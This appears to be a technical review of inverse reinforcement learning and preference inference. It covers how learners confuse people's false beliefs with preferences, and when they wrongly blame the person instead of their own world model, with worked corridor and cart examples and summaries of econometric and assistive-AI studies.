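Economists care about this because they often want to predict behaviour under conditions nobody has observed. For example, one team estimated Danish car buyers' preferences from their behaviour under very high taxes on new cars, to predict what they would do if the taxes fell. Some predictions of this kind are the same for every reward function that fits the observed behaviour, and Rawat and Rust cite work on how to recognise them. Others depend entirely on the choice of h.

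### Rational expectations

The usual way to deal with the twelve unknown beliefs is to assume rational expectations, meaning that the person's beliefs about the outcomes of actions match the true probabilities. The learner can then estimate those probabilities by counting what followed each action in its records. *Dynamic Decisions under Subjective Expectations* (An, Hu and Xiao, 2018) calls the assumption ubiquitous in economic models of this type.

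In practice, the learner does not have the true probabilities, so it uses its own estimate in place of the person's beliefs. In the corridor example with β = 1, the robot uses its estimate of 0.1, solves 0.1 × r − 3 = 2, and infers that being on time is worth 50. If the person actually believes the probability is 0.5 and values being on time at 10, the robot's figure is five times too high. The error is the same whether the false belief was the person's or the robot's. A robot that acted on this figure would recommend any corridor with more than a 6 percent chance of being clear, although a person who values being on time at 10 should not risk one with less than a 30 percent chance.

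The same thing happens in longer problems. If the person believes p and the learner's world model is q, the learner can fit the behaviour exactly with the reward function

r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ [p(s′ | s, a) − q(s′ | s, a)] V(s′)

When a learner and a person disagree about the world, the learner mistakes the disagreement for a preference, whose strength is proportional to what is at stake. In the corridor example, the robot could keep the value of being on time at 10 and infer that the person also values the short corridor itself at (0.5 − 0.1) × 10 = 4. Missing information has a similar effect. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, warns that when a model omits part of the traveller's situation, the learned reward can include the effects of their beliefs and constraints.

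Some newer methods are called model-free because they never estimate where actions lead. Instead, they calculate directly from recorded sequences of situation, action and next situation. This does not avoid the problem, because these methods treat what happened next as what the person expected to happen. Rawat and Rust point out that these methods therefore implicitly assume rational expectations.

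There is reason to think people's beliefs are sometimes close to the truth. The economist Charles Manski argued that one generation could learn the right probabilities by watching an earlier one. An and colleagues report that he made exceptions for cases where something had changed between the two generations, or where the later one had seen only part of what happened. Either would also make a learner's map wrong.

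Surveys that ask people what they expect often find large errors. An and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which people's beliefs about how long they would live differed substantially from official statistics. By the study's estimate, this difference made young people save 30 percent too little. An economist who assumed that young people knew the statistics would have to conclude that they don't care much about old age.

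Beliefs also vary widely, according to *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models* (2025), while rational expectations assumes that everyone has the same ones. The paper proposes a weaker requirement, that people's beliefs about prices be approximately right when conditions are stable and there is a long record to learn from. This seems sensible, but it gives a preference learner less information about what people believe, because approximately right beliefs can still contain the errors the learner has to detect.

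Companies can hold false beliefs too. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a survey of research on competition between firms, describes a study that found significant evidence of biased beliefs at Burger King. When the researchers assumed unbiased beliefs instead, they substantially underestimated how much competition affected the company.

### Other assumptions and what they cost

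Assuming rational expectations removes the unknown beliefs but not the shaping problem, so a learner still needs at least one more assumption. Alternatively, the learner can replace rational expectations with a different assumption.

| What the learner assumes | What it recovers | Does its world model have to be right? |
|---|---|---|
| Rational expectations, and a known reward for one action in each situation | The other rewards | Yes |
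| Rational expectations, and the same rewards in two different environments | All rewards, up to a constant | Yes, in both environments |
| Known rewards | Beliefs | Only for judging whether the beliefs are true |
| Rewards and beliefs that stay the same as a final date approaches | Both | Only for judging whether the beliefs are true |

All four also need the learner to have the right list of situations and the right behavioural model.

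### Fixing one reward per situation

A normalising action is one whose reward the learner takes as known. In the problem with three situations, one such action per situation fixes three of the six rewards. The three choice probabilities then determine the other three, provided the learner knows where actions lead.

Sometimes there is a natural choice of reward to fix in advance. Rawat and Rust describe a model of people who read serial fiction online, where the researchers set the reward for giving up on a story to zero. That is plausible, since a reader who stops neither pays nor reads anything further. The corridor example also has two known rewards, 3 for being late and 0 for missing the meeting. If being late were really worth 1, the person in the top row would need to value being on time at only 6 to behave the same way, and we could not detect the error from the data. *Inverse Reinforcement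 Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes the general point that a normalisation always selects some reward function, but not necessarily the person's own.

A normalising action doesn't help the learner identify the person's beliefs either. The learner has already used its three data points to infer the rewards, so it has to take the beliefs from its own world model.

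### Watching the person in two environments

The rerouted corridor suggests another solution, which is to observe the person in more than one environment. Repeated morning walks down the short corridor would have corrected the learner that inferred a love of the atrium. Cao and colleagues gave the 2021 proof mentioned earlier, that two environments can determine the rewards up to a constant. The proof requires that the person has the same rewards in both environments and that the environments differ in the right way.

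"In the right way" has an exact meaning. Let T and T̃ be the probabilities of moving between situations in the two environments, and let γ and γ̃ be the discount factors. Suppose that two functions w and w̃ satisfy

w(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s′ | s, a) w̃(s′)

for every situation and action. The environments are value-distinguishing if this can happen only when w or w̃ is constant. Each side of the equation is a shaping term with its sign reversed, so the condition says that no real change to the rewards can go unnoticed in both environments.

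With three situations and two actions, the two environments provide six choice probabilities. The learner needs only five numbers, because the constant can be chosen freely, so the sixth serves as a check. If the six are inconsistent, no reward function explains the behaviour in both environments, and at least one assumption must be false. Cao and colleagues warn that if the environments differ only slightly, small errors in the estimated probabilities can cause large errors in the rewards.

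In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) turned the result into a method for choosing environments. Their learner has a fixed set of environments and can ask an expert to demonstrate a task in any of them. It first goes through each environment to get a rough estimate of the rewards. Then it repeatedly picks the environment where a demonstration should most reduce its remaining uncertainty. In their experiments, this method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than others to learn rewards that worked equally well across environments. They suggest using it where environments are easy to change and experts are expensive, for instance in a robotics laboratory that can vary the weight or friction of objects.

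Both results assume that the learner and the person both know how each environment works. The first assumption is reasonable in a laboratory because the researchers set the weights themselves. The second is less safe, since a person who has not noticed that a box is heavier will lift it as if it were light. Villin and colleagues show that their guarantees still hold if the person's behaviour falls short of the best possible, with an extra error proportional to the shortfall.

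Observing a person in a second environment may not expose a false belief. Suppose someone assigns a value of 10 to being on time, but always believes a corridor's chance of being clear is half its true chance. In one building, the true chance is 0.8, so they believe it is 0.4, and their log-odds of taking the short corridor are 0.4 × 10 − 3 = 1. In another, the true chance is 0.6, so they believe it is 0.3, and their log-odds are 0. A learner given the true chances uses them in place of the person's beliefs. It solves 0.8 × r − 3 = 1 for the first building and 0.6 × r − 3 = 0 for the second, and gets r = 5 both times. Both answers are half the true value, even though their agreement looks like confirmation.

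An error in the learner's maps can go undetected in the same way. If the person is right about both buildings but the maps show half the true chances, the learner infers r = 20 from each building. Comparing two environments reveals a false belief or a bad map only when the error differs between them so that no single reward function fits the behaviour in both. Even then, the mismatch does not show whether the person or the map is wrong.

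### Known rewards: the tennis servers

If the learner knows what the person wants, it can use their choices to infer what they believe. Professional tennis comes close, because a server presumably wants to win the service game. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) studied whether leading players served to the receiver's left, right or body. For each direction, they estimated the chance that the serve would land in and the chance that the server would then win the rally.

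They made these estimates in two ways. The first used only what happened after each serve. The second also had to fit the server's choice of direction, assuming that the server was trying to win and acted on the estimated chances. Anderson and colleagues treat the first set as the truth and the second as the server's beliefs, and interpret the gap as the server's error.

The apparent errors lost the players many games. Rafael Nadal won 71 percent of his service games against Novak Djokovic. By the first set of estimates, the best strategy would have won 91.5 percent, as long as Djokovic did not adapt to it. Anderson and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to wrong beliefs rather than an inability to optimise, because the players' serves were close to the best response to the beliefs inferred in the study.

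However, the inferred beliefs depend on how far ahead we assume the server plans. If Nadal planned for the whole game when serving to Roger Federer, the beliefs that explain his serves imply that he would win 64 percent of those games. If he thought only about the current point, they imply 81 percent. He actually won 79 percent. The whole-game version fitted best in only one of ten pairings of server and receiver. The fitted models also left little room for random choice, so they could match a player's varied serves only if the player thought all three directions were about equally good. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that the fitting procedure distorts the beliefs to match the serves.

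Whether the players were wrong at all depends on the first set of estimates. For Nadal against Djokovic, these came from 1,405 serves, and picking the best strategy from noisy estimates tends to exaggerate the gain. Anderson and colleagues checked this by varying the estimates at random hundreds of times, and the advantage remained. But they centred the variations on the estimates that had produced the strategy, so the check could not show whether those estimates were too favourable. The predicted win rate of 91.5 percent is also higher than the best actual rate in the ten pairings, 88.5 percent. Nadal could probably have improved his serve, but the estimate of how much is only as reliable as the researchers' model of tennis.

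Few settings have such a clear goal. Games are the main exception. Reddy and colleagues' Lunar Lander software likewise learned players' beliefs from tasks with known goals.

### Recovering beliefs and values together

An and colleagues showed that an observer can sometimes recover rewards and beliefs together. Their main method is for decisions with a final date, such as working until retirement. The future matters less as the date approaches, so people's choices change even if their rewards and beliefs do not. The observer can learn about people's expectations from how their choices change. The method requires that rewards and beliefs stay the same throughout, so it does not work for people who learn from experience. The observer must also know the discount factor and the distribution of the random part of people's choices.

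When there is no final date, behaviour settles into a fixed pattern and no longer provides this information. An and colleagues then need another feature of the person's situation, one that affects rewards in a simple way and changes according to probabilities the observer knows. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* describes this as assuming rational expectations for that one feature. So the observer still needs a correct world model, but only for that feature.

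They applied the approach to a long-running survey of American households to study whether married women took paid work. Low-income households were too optimistic about their income rising, and high-income households overestimated the chance of a fall. In a simulation with accurate beliefs, women in low-income and middle-income households worked more, and women in high-income households worked less. A model with rational expectations would have attributed these differences to how much the women wanted to work.

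An and colleagues inferred the households' beliefs from their choices, but could not show from the choices that the beliefs were false. They therefore compared the beliefs with how incomes in the survey actually changed. A household that knows about a coming promotion is right to expect more than the average, but such private information should roughly cancel out over a large group. The effect of a recession during the survey years would not cancel out. In that case, the households could have been right about normal times and the researchers' estimate wrong.

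## Estimating a user's false beliefs against the learner's own world model

An economist can stop after inferring a household's beliefs, but an assistant also has to decide whether its user's beliefs are false and what to do if they are. The Lunar Lander software mentioned earlier does both. Reddy and colleagues built it on the assumption that someone who plays badly is choosing actions that would be good if their world model were correct.

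### From button presses to beliefs

Suppose a person drives a small cart along a corridor using two buttons, labelled left and right. In some trials the goal is a desk at the right-hand end, and in others it is a lift at the left-hand end. A single press decides where the cart goes. Reaching the goal is worth 2 and reaching the other end is worth 0. The person presses the left button 88 percent of the time when the goal is the desk, and the right button 88 percent of the time when it is the lift.

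Reddy and colleagues' method starts from tasks like these, where the software already knows the rewards. Records of what happened after each action cannot show what the person expected to happen, so the software has to infer that from the actions the person chose.

For each task i, it fits a function Q_i that gives the value of every action in every situation, as the person sees it. Q_i has to meet two requirements. Under the noisy-choice formula with β = 1, it must make the person's recorded actions likely. It must also satisfy the soft Bellman equation, a version of the earlier equation that links Q to the person's beliefs:

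Q_i(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) [R_i(s, a, s′) + γ V_i(s′)]

Here R_i is the known reward, V_i is the value of a situation, calculated from Q_i as in the econometric model, and T is the person's belief about where each action leads. T has no subscript because the person holds the same beliefs in every task. Without this equation, we could fit Q_i to the button presses and learn nothing about the person's beliefs.

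Enforcing the equation exactly is difficult, so Reddy and colleagues turn it into a penalty. Let δ_i(s, a) be the left side of the equation minus the right side. The software then looks for the Q functions and the beliefs T that minimise

cost = −Σ log π_i(a | s) + (ρ/2) Σ δ_i(s, a)²

The first sum runs over the recorded actions in every task, and π_i is the probability that the noisy-choice formula gives each one. The second sum runs over all tasks, situations and actions, and ρ sets how heavily violations count.

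In the cart example, let q be the probability the person assigns to the buttons being reversed. When the goal is the desk, the left button is worth 2q to the person and the right button 2(1 − q), a difference of 4q − 2. The first part of the loss is lowest when the difference is 2, which is the log-odds of 88 percent. The second part is zero only if the difference equals 4q − 2. Both conditions hold when q = 1, so the software estimates that the person is certain the buttons are reversed.

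The software can now help with new tasks, even without knowing the goal. When the person presses a button, the software uses T to find where they expect to end up, then takes the action that leads there according to its own world model. If the outcomes are uncertain, it chooses the action whose predicted outcomes are closest to the expected ones, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If the cart's buttons work as labelled, the software responds to a press on "left" by sending the cart right, which is what the person wanted.

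### Why one task is not enough

With data from only one task, the software may infer that the person believes every action reaches the goal from any starting point. For example, if the goal were always the desk, the software could explain a press of the left button by inferring that the person believes this button takes the cart to the desk from anywhere in the building.

Reddy and colleagues' first remedy is to use several tasks with different goals, so that one set of beliefs has to explain the person's actions in all of them. A person who thought the left button took the cart wherever they liked would also press it when the goal was the lift. Villin and colleagues want to learn the rewards, so they do the reverse, keeping the rewards fixed and varying the environment.

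The second remedy is a prior that ties the person's beliefs to the real dynamics:

T(s′ | s, a) = Σ T_real(s′ | s, a′) f(a′ | s, a)

The sum runs over every action a′. The function f gives the probability that somebody who chose a would have chosen a′ if they had understood the controls perfectly. Under this prior, a person can be wrong about which button does what, but cannot expect an outcome that no button produces, such as a jump straight to the desk. T_real is the software's own world model, so any errors in that model carry over into the prior.

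### Tests with simulated people

Reddy and colleagues first tested the method on simulated people whose false beliefs they had chosen. One test used a 7 by 7 grid in which any square could be the goal. The simulated people had mixed up the four movement buttons, either the same way everywhere or differently in different parts of the grid. The software received 1,000 demonstrations per training task. It recovered the beliefs more accurately as the number of tasks grew, and did better when the mix-up was the same everywhere. The prior helped in some of those cases, but inconsistently when the mix-up varied across the grid.

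In another test, a simulated person steered a point towards a target on a flat surface. The buttons controlled acceleration, but the person behaved as if the buttons controlled velocity and no speed carried over from one step to the next. This person tended to swing back and forth around the target or leave the area. The software estimated eight numbers describing the person's beliefs about motion and correctly identified both false beliefs. With its assistance, the person moved more or less straight to the target.

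In a third test, Reddy and colleagues checked whether the method helps a learner infer what people want. The demonstrator was again a simulated person with mixed-up buttons. Standard IRL, which assumed that the person understood the buttons, failed to learn the rewards. The same algorithm learned them accurately when they first estimated the person's beliefs from tasks with known rewards and gave it those estimates. Estimating beliefs and rewards at the same time worked better than a random policy but much worse than this two-step approach. Their method can in principle run without known rewards, but they found that this usually made the beliefs too hard to learn.

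### Twelve people play Lunar Lander

The study with real people had 12 participants, who each played 45 rounds of Lunar Lander with assistance and 45 without. Each of the nine tasks was to land the craft between two flags at a different site. Reddy and colleagues described the game's physics with seven numbers, such as engine power and game speed. They drew 100 random settings of these numbers and estimated how much weight the players' beliefs gave to each setting.

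The players acted as if the game ran more slowly than it did. With assistance they landed successfully far more often and crashed far less often (F(1, 11) = 109.58 for successes and 126.33 for crashes, p < 0.0001 for each). The craft's average speed fell by 30 percent, and players went from 18 actions per minute to 84, which helped them keep the craft stable. On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

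This is good evidence that the assistance works, but weaker evidence that false beliefs were the problem. Researchers can't directly observe what a player believes, so Reddy and colleagues treat the success of the assistance as support for the diagnosis. But a slower craft would also help people who understood the physics but could not react in time. Reddy and colleagues also note that people who know the real dynamics may plan with a simpler version because the full calculation is too hard. Without assistance, players rated the statement "I intuitively understood the physics of the game" 4.58 on average, slightly above the neutral score of 4.

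The study also did little to test individual diagnosis, because in effect it found one misconception that everybody shared. To let some people play with assistance first, the software assisted each player using beliefs estimated from earlier players. The researchers then checked that the player's own rounds gave the same result.

The method also assumes that the person's beliefs stay the same and that the person is pursuing the goal specified in the software. Reddy and colleagues defend the first assumption for people who have practised with a system and still find it unintuitive. Both assumptions are less likely to hold for beginners. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, players corrected most of their recorded misconceptions as they played, and on 57 occasions a player had not worked out the goal of a level. Software that assumed these players were pursuing the goal could wrongly attribute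 their exploration to a false belief about the controls.

### When the user is right about the controls

Reddy and colleagues allow for software that learns the real dynamics separately. But in all of their experiments the simulation supplied those dynamics, so they could not test what happens when the software gets them wrong.

Suppose a technician rewired the cart last week so that each button now sends it in the direction opposite to its label. The person knows this, but the software's world model still follows the labels. The person presses the same buttons as before, 88 percent of the time, so the fit again gives q = 1. This estimate of the person's belief is accurate, and this time the belief is true. Because the belief differs from the software's own world model, the software treats the person as mistaken.

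When the person wants the desk and presses "left", the software infers that they expect the cart to go right. According to its own world model, the right button moves the cart right, so it sends that button's signal, and the rewired cart goes to the lift.

| Goal: the desk | Buttons work as labelled | Buttons are reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Who is wrong | The person | The software |
| Person's usual press | Left | Left |
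| Software's substitute | Right | Right |
| Success without assistance | 12 percent | 88 percent |
| Success with assistance | 88 percent | 12 percent |

The fit gives no warning, because it is equally good in both columns. The prior does not help either, because it assumes the person meant to press "right" and pressed "left" by mistake, although they pressed exactly what they intended. The prior can also exclude the truth. If the technician had connected the left button to a side door that is missing from the software's map, the prior would give no weight to the person expecting that door to open. The software would have to attribute the presses to some other false belief or to noise.

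A wrong map does less damage when the software is only trying to learn what the person values. If it estimates the person's beliefs without the prior and uses them to interpret their choices, it will correctly infer that they want the desk, whatever its own map contains. The map matters when the software assesses whether those beliefs are true, and when it acts.

Learning the dynamics separately would solve the cart problem if the software kept recording data, since a few presses would show that the buttons had changed. It would help less with a hazard that the person avoids. If the person always steers around a patch of wet floor, the software never records what happens to a cart that drives over it.

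### Inferring beliefs and values together

Tasks with known rewards are rare, so other methods try to work without them. Evans and colleagues do this in their café experiments by keeping the set of possible walkers small. Their program adds one trait to those described earlier, whether the walker foresees their own impatience, and tests combinations of traits across a grid of values. It starts with every combination equally likely, then weights each one by how well it predicts the route. The walker can also learn along the way, for instance by reaching a shop and finding it closed, whereas Reddy and colleagues assume that the user's beliefs stay fixed.

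The program's conclusions about beliefs and preferences are linked. If the walker who passed the noodle shop was confident that it was open, they probably like noodles a lot, since only someone who does would have gone that way for them. If they did not think it was open, the route is no evidence of how much they like noodles. The experimenters' map, which the program takes as correct, shows the shop as closed, so Evans and colleagues count the walker's belief as false when the walker gives more than an 85 percent probability to the shop being open.

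Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, come closer to treating the learner's world model as something that could be wrong. They list three unknowns: the person's rewards, the person's beliefs about the dynamics, and the real dynamics. Their method maximises

Σ [log π(a | s) + log P(s′ | s, a)]

over the recorded steps. The policy π depends on the rewards and the person's beliefs, while P describes the real dynamics. In principle, this leaves room for the person's beliefs, the learner's model of the world, or both to need correcting.

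In their experiments, however, Herman and colleagues assumed that the person knew the real dynamics perfectly, so the person's beliefs and the real dynamics became a single unknown. Their simulated traveller crossed a landscape taken from satellite images, where a step in the chosen direction succeeded 80 percent of the time on open ground and 30 percent of the time in forest. Because the traveller knew these dynamics, the learner could use the choice of route as evidence about the terrain, including places the traveller never entered. A detour around a forest, for example, suggested that the forest was hard to cross. Using this evidence gave more accurate estimates of both the terrain and the rewards than methods that estimated the terrain from observed movements alone, especially when there were few demonstrations.

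The learner therefore corrected its own world model by treating the person's beliefs as accurate, as the cart software should have done after the rewiring. The same assumption would mislead it if the person avoided an easy forest because of a false rumour. Herman and colleagues left differences between a person's beliefs and reality for future work. Reddy and colleagues' simultaneous approach, which did poorly in their third test, was a variant of this method that allowed beliefs and reality to differ.

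Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace the choice between trusting and not trusting the person with a sliding scale. Their method maximises the average of

log π(a | s) + λ log P̂(s′ | s, a)

where P̂ is the person's supposed belief about the dynamics and s′ is what actually happened. The number λ states in advance how accurate the person's beliefs are. If it is large, the beliefs must agree with the recorded outcomes, which amounts to rational expectations. If it is close to zero, the beliefs can be almost anything that explains the actions.

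Wei and colleagues point out that a fit without such a constraint cannot separate high rewards from over-optimism. They tested three values of λ on a 5 by 5 grid where an expert travelled to the top right corner, which held all of the true reward. With λ = 0.001, the corner and the two squares next to it received only 39 percent of the inferred reward, and the inferred beliefs included diagonal moves towards the goal, which the rules did not allow. These three squares received 91 percent with λ = 0.5 and 89 percent with λ = 10, and the inferred beliefs included fewer illegal moves.

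A high λ suits this expert, who understood the grid. Wei and colleagues did not test people with false beliefs, but list priors for biased demonstrators as future work. They treat the recorded outcomes as the truth throughout. Suppose the cart software is no longer given the goals, and all its records of what the buttons do predate the rewiring. With a large λ, it has to assume that the person believes the labels, so it infers that someone who presses "left" wants the lift. With a small λ, it can infer that they want the desk and believe the buttons are reversed, a belief that its records contradict. λ decides whether the person seems to have a different preference or a false belief, and no setting allows for the possibility that the records are out of date.

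### Newer systems

Recent work diagnoses users' false beliefs in more detail, but it still measures users against a world model that the researchers supply. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, trace false beliefs to forgetting. Their simulated users look at an object in one room, then have to walk to whichever end of a corridor has a matching object. At every step, a user may forget what they saw. Users with perfect memory go straight to the right end. Those with a 70 percent chance of forgetting go back to check, and those who forget immediately don't look at the object and just guess.

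The assistant tracks many possible combinations of forgetting rate and current memory, and gives more weight to those that predict the user's next move. Its average error in estimating the forgetting rate fell by 90 percent within 45 steps. It then learned not to intervene when users had good memories, to remind moderately forgetful users of what they had seen or suggest a move, and to rely more on suggesting moves to users who would immediately forget a reminder.

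Zhu and colleagues give the assistant the true layout and the goal's location, and they acknowledge as a limitation that both the user model and the inference method have access to the true dynamics. An assistant without this information could misread a user who goes back to the first room because they saw a colleague swap the object. It would mistake this for forgetting and remind the user of the old object.

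*Fix the Mind, Not the Move* (Hiranaka, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tries to correct the user's false belief so that they do better next time. Its example is a novice cook who puts a raw egg in the microwave. Reddy and colleagues' approach would replace the action. The paper's system, SENSEI, would instead explain that sealed shells can explode. SENSEI starts with an expert's knowledge, written as a list of rules about objects and actions. It compares the expert's plan with the user's, predicts which rules the user has wrong, and turns the differences into tips.

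In a study of 20 people playing a cooking game, the researchers withheld instructions such as how to open a locked door. SENSEI identified and corrected 89.5 percent of the resulting gaps, and the overlap between the users' plans and the expert's rose from 0.736 to 0.844. But only 55.5 percent of its corrections were needed. In an average session, people received 1.90 helpful tips and 1.64 tips about things they already knew. They still rated SENSEI's helpfulness at 4.27 out of 5.

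These false alarms did little harm because the expert's rules were correct, so even an unnecessary tip was true, but with outdated rules it could be false. SENSEI defines a knowledge gap as any difference from the expert, so a user who knows more than the expert also has a gap. Hiranaka and colleagues warn that, outside closed tasks like these, the system could penalise people for valid alternatives. A cook with a container designed for microwaving eggs might still get the warning about explosions.

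One of their experiments suggests a partial remedy. They trained a version of SENSEI by comparing users not with the expert but with other randomly chosen users, who also had misconceptions. On a simulated breakfast task, the share of its corrections that were both needed and accurate rose from 66 to 92 percent, while the share of gaps it corrected fell from 76 to 64 percent. Hiranaka and colleagues think training on pairs of fallible people taught the system to require stronger evidence before diagnosing a misconception. The gain in precision was much smaller on the other two tasks, and in all three the expert's rules still determined which corrections counted as accurate.

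## Why the fitted model puts the error in the person

The cart software and SENSEI both attribute errors to the user because of how they are fitted, not because anyone designed them to do so. A learner adjusts some quantities until the recorded behaviour becomes likely, and holds the rest constant. When someone does something unexpected, fitting can account for it only by changing the adjustable quantities. In most preference learners, these all describe the person: what they want, how reliably they choose, which biases they have, or what they believe. The world model usually stays fixed.

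The tendency therefore follows from the learner's design. It is present before the learner has seen any data, and more data of the same kind will not remove it.

### What common learners hold fixed

| Learner | Holds fixed | Adjusts | What a surprise becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL | World model, β, and the assumption that the person believes the world model | Reward function | A preference, or noise if no reward function explains it |
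| Bobu and colleagues | World model and the list of things people can care about | Reward function and β | A preference or noise |
| Shah and colleagues | World model | Planner and reward function | A bias or a preference |
| Reddy and colleagues, when estimating beliefs | World model, β and the rewards of the training tasks | The person's beliefs | A false belief |
| Afolabi and colleagues | Model of how drivers react | Map | A hidden pedestrian |

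The last row shows that the error can go the other way. Afolabi and colleagues' car updates its map with Bayes' rule:

P(map | action) ∝ P(action | map) × P(map)

The first factor on the right is the driver model, which was estimated from a fifth of the simulator data and then held fixed. If the driver ahead brakes to read a street sign, the car raises its estimate of the probability that somebody is crossing, by an amount that depends on how often drivers in the data braked when nobody was crossing. That was probably rare in the simulator, because the drivers were told to hold a steady speed and had little to brake for except pedestrians. On a street with more distractions, the same driver model would put too many pedestrians on the map.

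In one case, we can calculate the error in the inferred rewards exactly. Villin and colleagues show that if a person's true rationality coefficient is β* and the learner assumes β, the learner recovers the person's rewards multiplied by β*/β. Suppose someone values tea one point above coffee and chooses with β* = 3. A learner that assumes β = 1 infers a gap of three points, because it attributes the person's unexpectedly reliable choices to a stronger preference for tea.

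Bobu and colleagues describe a robot arm that can represent only one preference, about distance from the table. When a person pushes the arm towards the table, the robot learns the right weight. When the person instead turns the arm to keep a coffee mug upright, the robot cannot represent the reason. If β is fixed, the robot learns fictitious weights for distance from the table and its movements oscillate. If β is free, it treats the correction as noise and learns much less from it. That is safer, but the robot still attributes the misfit to the person, who had a sensible reason for turning the arm.

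A person's false beliefs can also end up in the inferred reward function. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) simulates people who underestimate how often their moves will go wrong. The learner assumes these people know the true odds and choose noisily, and its reward estimates get worse as their beliefs become less accurate.

These results confirm the mechanism, but partly by construction, since a learner that can adjust only rewards has to make its errors in the rewards. A more direct test would show a learner unexpected behaviour with known causes, some in the person and some in the map, and count how often the learner attributed it to each. No one seems to have published such an experiment.

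### What one detour shows

A learner that allows for errors in its map can attribute some surprises to the map, though it may still attribute most of them to the person. Suppose a robot assigns a probability of 0.02 to its map being wrong and the short corridor being blocked. If the map is right, there is a 0.05 probability that the person falsely believes the corridor is blocked. People take the long way with probability 0.9 if the short way is blocked or they believe it is, and 0.1 otherwise. The person takes the long way.

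| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of a detour | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.931 | 0.1 | 0.0931 | 0.60 |
| False belief | 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.049 | 0.9 | 0.0441 | 0.28 |
| Wrong map | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.0180 | 0.12 |

The products add up to 0.1552, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. Given its starting assumptions, the robot correctly assigns an 88 percent probability to the person having made a mistake.

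Now suppose the same person takes the long way every day. Each further detour multiplies the first product by 0.1 and the other two by 0.9, so the slip soon drops out. The other two keep their original ratio of 0.049 to 0.02, however long this goes on. The probability that the map is wrong therefore approaches 0.02 / 0.069, or 0.29, and stops there. That figure comes entirely from the numbers the designer put in. (The calculation leaves out the possibility that the person likes the long corridor. A liking would behave much like a false belief here, since it also lasts from day to day.)

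Different people provide better evidence, because their false beliefs need not coincide. If the map is right, a randomly chosen person takes the long way with probability 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14. If it is wrong, the probability is 0.9. Three people who each take one detour give

0.02 × 0.9³ = 0.01458 for a wrong map, and 0.98 × 0.14³ = 0.00269 for a right one.

The probability of a wrong map is then 0.01458 / 0.01727, or 0.84.

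This depends on the three people being independent. If they all heard the same rumour, they provide little more evidence than one person would. Suppose there is a 0.01 probability that a rumour has convinced everybody that the corridor is blocked, and other false beliefs are slightly rarer, which keeps each person's total chance of a false belief at 0.05. Three detours then raise the probability of a wrong map to only 0.61. No number of detours can raise it above 0.67, because people would behave the same way whether the map was wrong or everybody believed the rumour.

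The table gives the probability of a wrong map in each case.

| Detours in a row | Same person | Different people, independent | Different people, possible rumour | Any people, map assumed right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.29 | Over 0.99 | 0.67 | 0 |

The last column shows the usual design. Bayes' rule multiplies prior probabilities, so an explanation that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the robot observes. After three detours by one person, this robot assigns a 97 percent probability to that person holding a false belief. If thirty different people in a row take the long way, it infers that each of them probably slipped, and gives each a 32 percent chance of holding a false belief. Thirty such detours have a probability of about 2 in 10²⁶ under the robot's model, but the model contains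 no other explanation.

Combining several people's behaviour is practical. *Multi-Agent Variational Occlusion Inference Using People as Sensors* (2021) describes a system that uses the behaviour of several drivers at once to fill in the hidden parts of a car's map. The rumour problem presumably applies there too, since a queue of cars that brake because the first one braked provides evidence from only one driver.

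### Two readings of the noise

The robot attributed most of the first detour to a slip. Whether a slip is a mistake depends on whether the noise in the noisy-choice formula represents the person failing to do what they intended or having reasons the robot couldn't see. Rawat and Rust trace these two interpretations to different traditions.

Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, starts with a probability for each possible reward function and updates these probabilities from the person's observed behaviour. It uses the noisy-choice formula and treats the noise as an optimisation error, but it calculates Q as if the person will choose perfectly from the next step onwards.

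In dynamic discrete choice, the person never misses, because they always choose the action with the highest Q(s, a) + ε(a), where ε(a) is the private amount that the analyst cannot see. If these amounts follow the Gumbel distribution and average zero, the expected amount for an action the person actually chose is

E[ε(a) | a chosen] = −(1/β) log P(a | s)

so the less likely an action was, the better the person's hidden reason for it must have been.

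If β = 1 and a person takes the long corridor 10 percent of the time, the formula implies that the long corridor is worth log 9, or about 2.2, less than the short one. Under the first reading, the person loses 2.2 with each detour. Under the second, their private reasons for the corridor they choose are worth an average of 2.3 on mornings when they take the long one and 0.1 when they take the short one. If the short corridor's Q is 0, they get about 0.1 on average on both kinds of morning, so they lose nothing by taking the detours.

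Whether the robot should help depends on which reading is right. If it made the person take the short corridor every day, they would gain an average of 0.1 × 2.2 = 0.22 per morning under the first reading and lose about 0.11 under the second. Data on a single choice cannot show which reading is right, because both predict detours on 10 percent of mornings. In longer problems the readings can predict different behaviour, since they calculate Q differently, but a learner that is free to choose the rewards can usually choose ones that remove the difference.

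Rawat and Rust mention another derivation of the same formula, by Matejka and McKay (2015), in which people decide how much to find out before choosing. Finding out more takes effort, so it can be sensible to choose without knowing everything. Under this reading, a detour may be a mistake that was not worth the effort of avoiding.

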